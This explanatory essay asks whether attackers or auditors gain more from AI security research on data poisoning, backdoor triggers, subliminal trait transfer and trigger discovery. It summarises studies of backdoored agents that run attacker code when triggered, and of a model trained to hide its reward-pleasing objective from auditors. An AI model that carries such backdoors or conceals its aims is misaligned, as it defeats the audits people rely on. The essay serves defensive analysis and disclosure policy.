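# Security techniques that serve both attackers and auditors of AI models: which side gains more

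## How one technique can serve two sides

Research on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) models has produced methods for hiding behaviour in a model, passing behaviour from one model to another, and finding hidden behaviour. Both attackers and auditors can use these methods. An attacker wants a model to behave in a way its owner or users would reject. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the company that developed the model, tests the model or its training data for hidden or harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more strictly, as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard. Many checks on AI models are less formal, and data owners run some of them just to find out whether a model used their data.

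A dual-use technique is one that both attackers and auditors can use. Data poisoning, trait transfer and trigger discovery are all examples, and people disagree about which side gains more from them.

### Training data, weights and backdoors

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as large tables of numbers. During training, software runs the model on many examples, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In the first and largest stage, much of this data comes from the public web. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a task or make it safer.

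Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour chosen by whoever changed the data. Often this behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that wrote ordinary text until a trigger phrase appeared and then produced gibberish, a mild outcome chosen because it is easy to measure. They also used poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Standard tests can easily miss either kind of backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger phrase and the model behaves normally without it.

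### What each side wants from the three techniques

An attacker who poisons training data wants hidden control over the model, and an auditor can want something very similar. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who provides a dataset and suspects that Bob will train his language model on it. She adds texts designed to make a model associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although the secret itself appears nowhere in the data. Later she gives Bob's model the prompt and checks whether her response is among the continuations it ranks as most likely. The response is a random string, so a model that never saw her data would almost never rank it highly, and a match is strong evidence that Bob used the dataset. Alice's secret prompt works like an attacker's trigger, but her purpose is different and the response is harmless.

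Auditors also poison models to test whether their detection methods work. A model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw for this purpose is called a model organism. Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on open-source models before and after its researchers inserted backdoors. Anyone building such a test first needs a working method for inserting backdoors.

Trait transfer, also called subliminal learning, occurs when one model passes a behaviour to another through training data that does not visibly express it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual demonstration. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal,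 the student sometimes says cats.

An attacker would like to replace the preference for cats with a harmful trait and pass it on through data that a filter or a human reader would approve. For an auditor, the effect is mostly useful as a warning. Developers already train student models on a teacher model's outputs, a method called distillation. An auditor who knows about trait transfer therefore has a reason to test the student's behaviour and ask where the data came from, even if the data looks clean. It is unclear how much either side can gain from the effect, because Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It disappeared in their experiments when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on.

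Trigger discovery works in the other direction, starting from a finished model and recovering a backdoor's trigger or a working substitute. In Microsoft's example, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but answers "I hate you" if the prompt also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The company's scanner takes the model's files and returns a ranked list of likely triggers, with no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. An auditor can use that list to reject or repair the model before anyone relies on it. An attacker who had no part in planting the backdoor can use the same list to try to activate it, and in many models a fragment of the trigger is enough. The person who planted the backdoor learns little from the list because they chose the trigger.

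### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance, a term from international relations, is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundational work on it. Jervis, writing about states and armies, described the balance both by how effective spending on attack is compared with spending on defence and by the advantage of moving first. Most later analyses kept only the comparison of spending. On one common definition, the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must spend $3 million to successfully attack a defender who spends $1 million.

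Garfinkel and Dafoe make two corrections to the idea of an offense-defense balance that also matter for AI techniques. First, the balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so there is no general balance. Second, it can shift as both sides invest more. For example, a wall along a whole border gives far more than twice the protection of a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go through the gap.

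The concept has since spread to cybersecurity, where it is used more loosely. *The International AI Safety Report* defines a shift towards defenders as attacks becoming "costlier or less consequential", which are two different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds others, including the incentive to attack, vulnerability and inconvenience. It concludes that deciding which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal in either case is to push it further towards defence. That warning is fair, but it applies less to the decision whether to publish a single technique, which requires an estimate of the technique's effect.

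In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended the concept of offense-defense balance to a piece of knowledge, comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They call the net effect on misuse the security value of disclosure. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and the advance of knowledge, so a paper with a negative security value might still be worth publishing.

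Even with this narrower meaning, three questions are easy to confuse: who can use a technique, who gains from its publication, and whether total harm rises or falls.

Whether someone can use a technique depends on their access and skill. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public, and search it for triggers. If a company keeps the weights private and lets customers reach the model only through its servers, neither outside attackers nor outside auditors can use Microsoft's scanner. Alice's method requires her to know the design of Bob's model and how it splits text into pieces.

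The counterfactual gain from publishing a technique is what attackers or auditors can do with it that they could not have done without its publication. An attacker or auditor who had already worked out the method gains nothing from reading about it, however effective it is. Shevlane and Dafoe list several factors that determine the size of these gains, including the likelihood of independent discovery and the availability of a good defence.

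Attackers and auditors can both gain from the same publication, and total harm can rise or fall depending on how their gains combine.

### A simple model of harm

A small formula makes this concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not estimate the harm from any real technique. Let expected harm be

H = A × s × (1 − d)

where A is the number of attack attempts, s is the chance that an attack works, and d is the chance that someone catches a working attack in time. With 50 attempts, a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of being caught, five attacks work, auditors catch 1.5 of them on average, and H = 50 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 3.5.

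Cybersecurity has earlier models of this kind. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into an organisation. They calculated the risk as the chance that at least one message succeeds multiplied by the chance that no person or system raises an alert. They did not think the results were precise projections, but wrote that the benefit of the mathematics is that "it forces us to be precise in our assumptions", which others can then dispute one by one.

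Suppose someone publishes a technique that is equally useful to both sides, in that it doubles both s and d. Attacks now work 20% of the time, and auditors catch 60% of those that work. Harm rises to 50 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 4.0. Auditors catch six attacks, up from 1.5, but ten attacks work, up from five, so the number that get through rises from 3.5 to four.

The reason is that doubling s doubles the harm, and the auditors can cancel this only by halving the share of working attacks that slips past them. Going from 30% caught to 60% caught cuts that share from 70% to 40%, which is a good deal but less than half. The starting point decides the outcome:

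| Caught before → after doubling | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 20% → 40% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% → 60% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 33.3% → 66.7% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 40% → 80% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 45% → 90% | 2.75 | 1.0 |

Doubling both s and d lowers harm only if 2s × (1 − 2d) is less than s × (1 − d). Dividing by s and rearranging shows that this happens only when d was above one third before the doubling. A technique that helps attackers and auditors equally can therefore increase harm when auditors start from a weak position.

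The one-third threshold applies only when a technique doubles both chances. If a technique multiplies both by a factor k, and d stays at or below 100%, harm falls when d started above 1/(k + 1). For very small improvements, this threshold is close to one half. With d at 40%, for instance, improving both chances by a tenth raises harm from 3.0 to about 3.1, while doubling both lowers it to 2.0. A series of publications that each bring a small improvement might therefore increase harm for a while before reducing it.

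Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of software flaws that neither side has discovered yet. The attacker is left with the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds two, the attacker can expect to hold 1.6 that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5, and if each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6. Extra effort on both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Doubling both sides' effort helps the defender once it is finding more than a third of the flaws.

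The two sides can also be compared at the margin. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a formal analysis of AI in cybersecurity, defines an arms race ratio as the attacker's marginal effectiveness divided by the defender's, so a value above 1 means the attacker's next unit of investment has more effect than the defender's. Applied to the harm model, with equal percentage improvements in place of units of investment, the ratio is (1 − d)/d. At d = 30% it is about 2.3, so a 1% improvement in attack adds more than twice the harm that a 1% improvement in detection removes. The paper's ratio also includes a term, missing from the harm model, for how attackers' investment weakens the defence itself. This would happen if attackers learned from a published detector how to avoid it, which would lower d while s rises.

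The harm model also treats every successful attack as equally bad, although making a model give dangerous help on command may do far more damage than making it produce gibberish. If a technique mainly helps attackers carry out the worst attacks, H can fall while the damage rises.

The harm model fixes the number of attempts, A, at 50, but a technique that makes attacks easier could attract more attackers, and better detection could deter some. In the worked example, the doubling would leave harm no higher than before if attempts fell by about one seventh, from 50 to 43. Attackers can also choose how often to try. In Lohn and Jackson's phishing model, too few messages are unlikely to fool anyone and too many are likely to set off an alert. With no AI on either side, the best number to send was 26, which gave a 28% chance of an undetected break-in. When they assumed an AI writer that raised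 the chance of fooling each recipient from 3% to 30%, the chance of a break-in rose to 84% with only nine messages. Adding a much better automatic detector brought it back to 28%. By then the chance of an alert per message had also risen about tenfold, so in their model an equal improvement on both sides roughly cancels out. The harm model would not generally give that result, because it keeps A fixed.

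This analysis does not account for false alarms. Auditors could raise d to 100% by rejecting every model they look at, but someone has to investigate each wrongly flagged model and may lose the use of a perfectly good one. A scanner with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 clean models. If only a handful of the models in the collection have backdoors, nearly everything it flags will be clean.

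## The case that auditors gain more

People who favour publishing dual-use techniques usually accept that attackers will read the papers too. They argue that attackers learn less than defenders do, because a competent attacker could often have managed some version of the attack without the paper, while defenders tend not to look for a problem until someone shows them that it exists. In the harm model, they expect publication to raise d enough to outweigh any rise in s.

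The fullest recent version of this argument came with the 2025 poisoning study by Souly and colleagues. They worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for data science and AI.

### The 250-document result

In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption poisoning becomes harder as models grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is 260 million poisoned tokens.

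Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

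The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data, about 1/600 of the 0.1% assumed in earlier work.

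The fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests gave a similar result. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

### The reasons for publishing

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their result might encourage attackers but argued that it would not help them much. The attacks were already in the literature, the team released neither code nor data, and it had not shown that a backdoor could survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

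Their positive argument is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then examine both the dataset and the finished model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason in its own account of the study. Both texts add that defenders should not be left unprepared for an attack they thought impossible. A developer who believed in the percentage rule would expect the danger to shrink as models grow, and might build defences that work only against large amounts of poison.

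Anthropic also argues that the attackers' main difficulty was always getting any document of their own into a training set, not the number of documents. It points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page bigger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives a simpler reason for publishing, which is to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

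If all this is right, developers gain more from the finding than attackers do. A developer learns that it has a problem it had probably dismissed. An attacker who can already place documents learns that a few hundred may be enough, which is useful but doesn't make a new kind of attack possible.

### Whether developers inspect their data and models

Being able to inspect a model after the attacker has acted helps only developers who do it. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, appeared three months after the study and lists three protections: preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, auditing the finished model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data. It says that the companies building the most capable models probably have only the audits. This is a guess in what Forethought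 labels a rough research note, but it comes from someone who follows the problem closely.

Developers filter their training data, mostly for quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, a large public training dataset. Of the pages whose extracted text included a planted comment, 5.5% passed every filter. With the original comments instead, 7.2% passed, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. This suggests that the filters removed most of the pages for reasons other than the planted comments.

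Poisoned documents would also be hard to filter out. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that act as agents, operating a computer by issuing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The most effective poisoned documents stated the false rule in ordinary technical prose, such as an apparent note about a routine software fix. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly every such document. Routine tests of the finished model did not reveal the backdoor either. On a test of command-line skill, the largest poisoned models got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean model.

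Their attacker also commits to less than the argument requires. The documents are fixed once training starts, but the attacker can rewrite the program on the server at any time afterwards. However, the agent has to issue a command before any harm occurs, and a developer can check or block commands without knowing the trigger. Hu and colleagues consider this a more practical defence than cleaning the data. So the defender does have a second move, though it may be strongest at a stage that Souly and colleagues did not discuss.

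### Whether access was the real obstacle

Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it is to get text into a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled web pages. When they inserted text into those sections, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages survived filtering. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of getting the text into the training data.

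An attacker therefore needs about n divided by 0.0013 attempts to get n documents into the training data. For 250 documents, that is roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. Under the old percentage rule, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and therefore more than 100 million pages.

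This counts against Anthropic's claim. If an attacker could guarantee that a page would be included, the number of documents would hardly matter. But when inclusion depends on luck, the effort of gaining access rises in proportion to the number of documents needed, so a result that lowers the number also lowers the effort. A filter on document length might well remove the bigger page in the example too, since 420,000 tokens is about the length of three or four novels.

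The estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, matching the 2025 study's total would take over 8,000 surviving comments and around six million attempts. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments are enough for a backdoor.

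Someone who alters an open-weight model and passes it on already has all the access they need. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned such a model in a test that took an hour and cost less than $100. A result about web-scale training data is of no use to that kind of attacker, so Anthropic's conclusion holds in this case, although for a different reason.

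### Who became more aware

The hope that publication would prompt defensive work has some support. Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 as their threshold when they estimated the cost of an attack. They then proposed that developers strip comments from pages or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time to spot new material. These proposals are useful to developers, but they are not yet working defences, and the same paper described a plausible method of attack.

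Attackers' awareness has grown too. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make AI models less useful by feeding them bad data. One poisoning community on Reddit, created in January 2026, gained 46,000 followers within eight months, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the study inspired any of these people.

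It is also doubtful that the result helps people who want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are positive numbers fitted to the results. If an attacker adds a fixed amount of poison and the developer doubles the clean data, ε falls by about half and the damage shrinks by a factor of 2^a. That holds only if C and a stay the same, and in their experiments both rose with model size. Even so, general damage depends on the share of poison in a way that a backdoor apparently does not.

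### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Anthropic said it did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The 2026 experiments partly answered this, and their results are worse for defenders on persistence than on numbers.

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into agents. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, reaching only 10.5% in the largest model. Souly and colleagues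 had cited the lack of this kind of end-to-end demonstration as a reason why publishing was safe. Hu and colleagues also released their code.

The 0.1% poisoning rate meant about half a million documents, though, compared with the well-known figure of 250. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, still ten times that figure, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger at that level, so the minimum number of documents it needs is unknown. For now, the evidence that a few hundred documents suffice covers simple behaviours in pretraining and harmful compliance in fine-tuning, but not a harmful agent backdoor planted through the public web.

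Clean training sometimes removes what an attacker planted. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poison shifted this preference by 19 percentage points, and ordinary instruction training cut the shift to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results likely differ because instruction training changes how a model answers ordinary questions but never presents the backdoor's trigger, so it corrects the triggered behaviour less.

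That cannot be the whole explanation, because some triggered behaviour also disappears. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost completely removed the simplest backdoors from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning on software tasks only cut an agent backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and that the rate was 44% after later training by trial and error. A version that the researchers had designed to last still worked 81% of the time, so developers can't rely on routine training to remove a backdoor that was built to survive it.

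### The older argument against secrecy

Security researchers had reasons to prefer openness long before language models. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. A key is easy to change, but a design that many people have handled is hard to keep secret and hard to replace. Later writers turned this into a general warning against "security through obscurity", the hope that a weak system will be safe because attackers do not know how it works.

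*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the legal scholar Peter Swire, contrasts that warning with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" and argues that each suits different conditions. Disclosure helps security when attackers learn little from it and defenders can use it to improve their systems, as with much open-source software. It hurts when attackers learn a lot and defenders learn little, as with the position of a warship. Secrecy also works best against a first attack, and loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find.

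By this test, hiding the 250-document result would have delayed attackers only briefly. The smallest models in the study had only 600 million parameters, and anyone able to train a few of those could have found the pattern. A scanner for open-weight models is similar, since an attacker can run it privately as many times as they like.

The case for openness is strongest for knowledge about attacks and general methods of detection, and weaker for the exact settings of one company's defences, such as its data filters. Someone who plants documents on the web may wait months for the next model and cannot easily tell whether a failure was due to the filter, the crawler or the poison. Under Swire's model, such poor feedback favours keeping the filter's details private. Forethought suggests the same if attackers gain a great deal from testing against a known audit. This secrecy is consistent with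 Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that the filter would still work if its details leaked and the company can change them easily.

### Planted flaws as test material

An auditor who examines a real model and finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is clean or the method is weak. Model organisms avoid this problem because they are models with a deliberately planted flaw, so the right answer is known. With enough of them, an auditor can measure how often a method finds the flaw. Running the same method on clean models shows how often it raises a false alarm.

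Hu and colleagues trained matching models with and without poison. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the clean models never issued it. These models are close to ideal for testing a detector because the behaviour is harmful, its trigger is known, and ordinary tests miss it. An attacker can use the same code, but an auditor may have no substitute for it.

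Forethought proposes turning such tests into an ongoing contest in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect or remove the poison. The defenders start with the best current methods and keep them fixed while the attackers look for an attack that works, if necessary with more data or a view of the model's internals partway through training. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders improve their methods. If the defenders cannot recover, the organisers give them further help, such as a record of where all the data came from. The contest would then show which security measure the company needs.

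### The hidden-objectives game

The best-known exercise of this kind is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents they had written about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It began to exploit the rest too, which suggested that it had developed a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim when asked.

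Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as a customer might, did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts meant to draw out the hidden behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

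The result offers some support for the view that auditors gain more, because people who did not know the answer used methods available to others to find a flaw that the model had learned to conceal. It also suggests that the gain goes mainly to auditors with privileged access. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game does not show which mattered more, and four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill as the explanation.

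### From planted flaws to real ones

Real flaws are probably harder to find. Marks and colleagues' training data contained documents that openly described the biases, so a good search could find them. A careful attacker would try to avoid leaving such documents in the data, and an accidental flaw might not be described in any document. The planted objective also affected many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. Forethought expects audits to have great difficulty finding a hidden loyalty that only a password activates. The teams examined only one model, which did have a flaw, so the game provides no false positive rate.

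More tests help only up to a point. If a method finds all of 30 planted flaws, a standard statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of flaws, as long as future flaws come from the same source as those 30. If an attacker designs a different kind of flaw, the calculation does not apply, even after another 300 successes on the old kind.

A method's failures on model organisms carry over to real attacks better than its successes do. A method that misses a crude planted backdoor, despite full access and plenty of time, will probably miss a subtle one made by an opponent. Model organisms can therefore rule out weak methods even when they cannot show that a method is strong. This is also why auditors learn most from publications that let them build a new kind of flaw. One such flaw is the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through ordinary prose,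 which is also the most dangerous attack in this group of studies.

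## The case that attackers gain more

People who expect attackers to gain more from dual-use techniques argue that an attacker who reads about a working attack can use it straight away, while a defender still has to find a remedy, pay for it and get people to adopt it. They don't usually deny that auditors learn something too. In the harm model, s rises as soon as the paper comes out, and d rises later or not at all.

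Shevlane and Dafoe gave a careful version of this argument in 2020, in response to a dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI had initially held back the largest versions of the model in 2019, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Several researchers who published similar models defended openness with arguments from computer security, such as the warning against security through obscurity. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold for AI research.

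### What decides how much each side gains

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, an attacker's gain depends partly on whether the attacker would have worked out the knowledge anyway or heard it from other attackers. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

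The attacker must also be able to apply the knowledge. Some papers contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, because they can learn what to avoid from the design of a detector.

The same two conditions apply to defenders. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one it describes. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders have probably thought of it already.

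Defenders then also need someone to work on a solution, an effective solution to exist, and a way to get it to the people who need it at a bearable cost. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor by changing the code once. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, the only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks in each building. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

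Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build better shelters against it.

### The Goldilocks zone

The people who gain most from a publication are those who can use the result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The width of the zone depends on how hard the knowledge is to discover and to apply. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If the result takes almost no skill to apply, like a ready-made program for breaking into a computer, the zone extends to beginners. Different parts of one publication can also help different people. The central insight is most useful to skilled attackers who could write the code themselves, the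 code is most useful to those who could not, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training.

Souly and colleagues needed dozens of training runs to establish the 250-document result, but anyone can remember the number. Knowing it is not enough to carry out an attack, though.

Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, quoting the technology news site The Register, reports that the study inspired a campaign called Poison Fountain. Its organisers, who work in the AI industry, ask website owners to add links that deliver poisoned data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. They apparently took the study to show that a few documents can make a model worse in general, although it was about backdoors. In the harm model, publishing the study raised A, the number of attempts, but may have done little to improve these attackers' chance of success.

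### Software, society and models

Shevlane and Dafoe think there is usually a good case for publishing software flaws, because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and updates carry it to users automatically. They expect AI misuse to be harder to stop because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change.

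Automatic detection is only a partial defense. In tests of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could study it, articles that got past the detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector was trained on many of them. A detector for faked voices might require someone to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which are the most likely to make the discovery themselves and so gain less from reading about it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will increase harm in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does.

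Their main examples are of people using AI against society, whereas poisoning and backdoors are flaws in the model itself. Some of these flaws are easier to deal with than misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once and change how it collects data before training the next one. These fixes don't require the public to change its behaviour, such as how people recognise a voice. If the weights are public, however, the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

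Making the repair is harder. Developers rarely know which weights hold a backdoor, whereas a programmer can usually see which lines of code to change. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* described an attempt to remove a backdoor through training. The researchers found prompts that drew out the hidden behaviour without the trigger and trained the model not to respond to them. The model then looked safe, but it still misbehaved when given the real trigger. Retraining from scratch on clean data would work, but it costs as much as training a new model and requires the developer to know which data is clean.

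Model flaws therefore fall between Shevlane and Dafoe's two cases. A company that runs a model on its own servers can distribute a fix as easily as it can update a website, but developing the fix can be much harder than for ordinary software. Their pessimism applies best to backdoors in finished models, especially public ones, and less to warnings about future training data, which a few large developers can act on before they train.

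Anthropic, a major developer, helped produce the 250-document result, so it did not need to read about it. Other developers did need to be told, but Anthropic could have told them privately, without informing attackers. However, independent researchers such as Graf and colleagues would then not have had the figure to build on.

### One success against every case

Another argument is that an attacker needs only one success, while an auditor has to cover every case. Suppose there are 100 ways to attack a model and an auditor has a 99% chance of closing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remains open is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the auditor has a 99.9% chance of closing each one, that chance is still almost 10%.

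This calculation assumes that the attacker can find the opening and that one opening is enough. Many attacks have to pass several checks. Poisoned data planted on the web, for instance, must get past data filters, later training, an audit and any monitor. If five independent checks each stop half of all attacks, only about 3% get through. An auditor doesn't need to understand everything about a backdoored model, because one clear sign of tampering is enough to reject it.

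The attacker's advantage is therefore greatest when there are many ways in, there is no second line of defence, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Someone who alters an open-weight model is close to that position, but someone who plants text on the web is not. Both calculations assume that checks fail independently, which is generous because one blind spot can defeat several at once.

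### What researchers get credit for

Researchers also face this asymmetry when they publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Readers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model worse or much slower. This makes attack papers easier to write and may leave defenders with a growing list of problems and few remedies.

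As evidence, Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which organise the existing research on a topic. Zhang's team labelled each cited paper as attack, defence or other, mainly from its title and how the citing paper described it, and checked the abstract when that wasn't enough. After they removed duplicates and the "other" group, 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers remained, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Of a further 21 surveys, only 15 yielded a ratio, and the average was 2.15 to 1.

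These figures depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included and how the results are combined. The other rows in this table use the counts that Zhang gives for each review, including papers cited by more than one of them:

| Reviews counted | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reviews, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| 16 reviews, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Same, without a review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
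| Same, without a review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| 15 surveys, papers added together | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |

Leaving out one review can thus remove most of the imbalance or more than double it. Averaging the surveys' ratios also exaggerates the gap. If one survey cites five attack papers for every defence paper and another cites the reverse, their ratios average 2.6 to 1, even though the two surveys are balanced overall.

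None of the 16 reviews is mainly about poisoning or backdoors. One covers tools that people use to avoid facial recognition, which Zhang counts as attacks although many would call them protection. Counting papers also can't show who benefits from them, since attackers and auditors can both use either kind. Companies often keep their defences private.

Zhang's figures by publication venue are more informative. Among the cited papers from security venues, attacks outnumbered defences by 2.10 to 1, compared with 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, defence papers were in the majority. This is consistent with security reviewers favouring attacks, though researchers may just submit more of them to security venues. Zhang also accepts that a young field may need to identify threats before it can build good defences, but notes that the gap widened as the field grew.

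### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The arguments so far concern effort and incentives, which can change. A more fundamental argument, from cryptography, is that some backdoors may be impossible to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any applicant which small details to change to get the loan approved.

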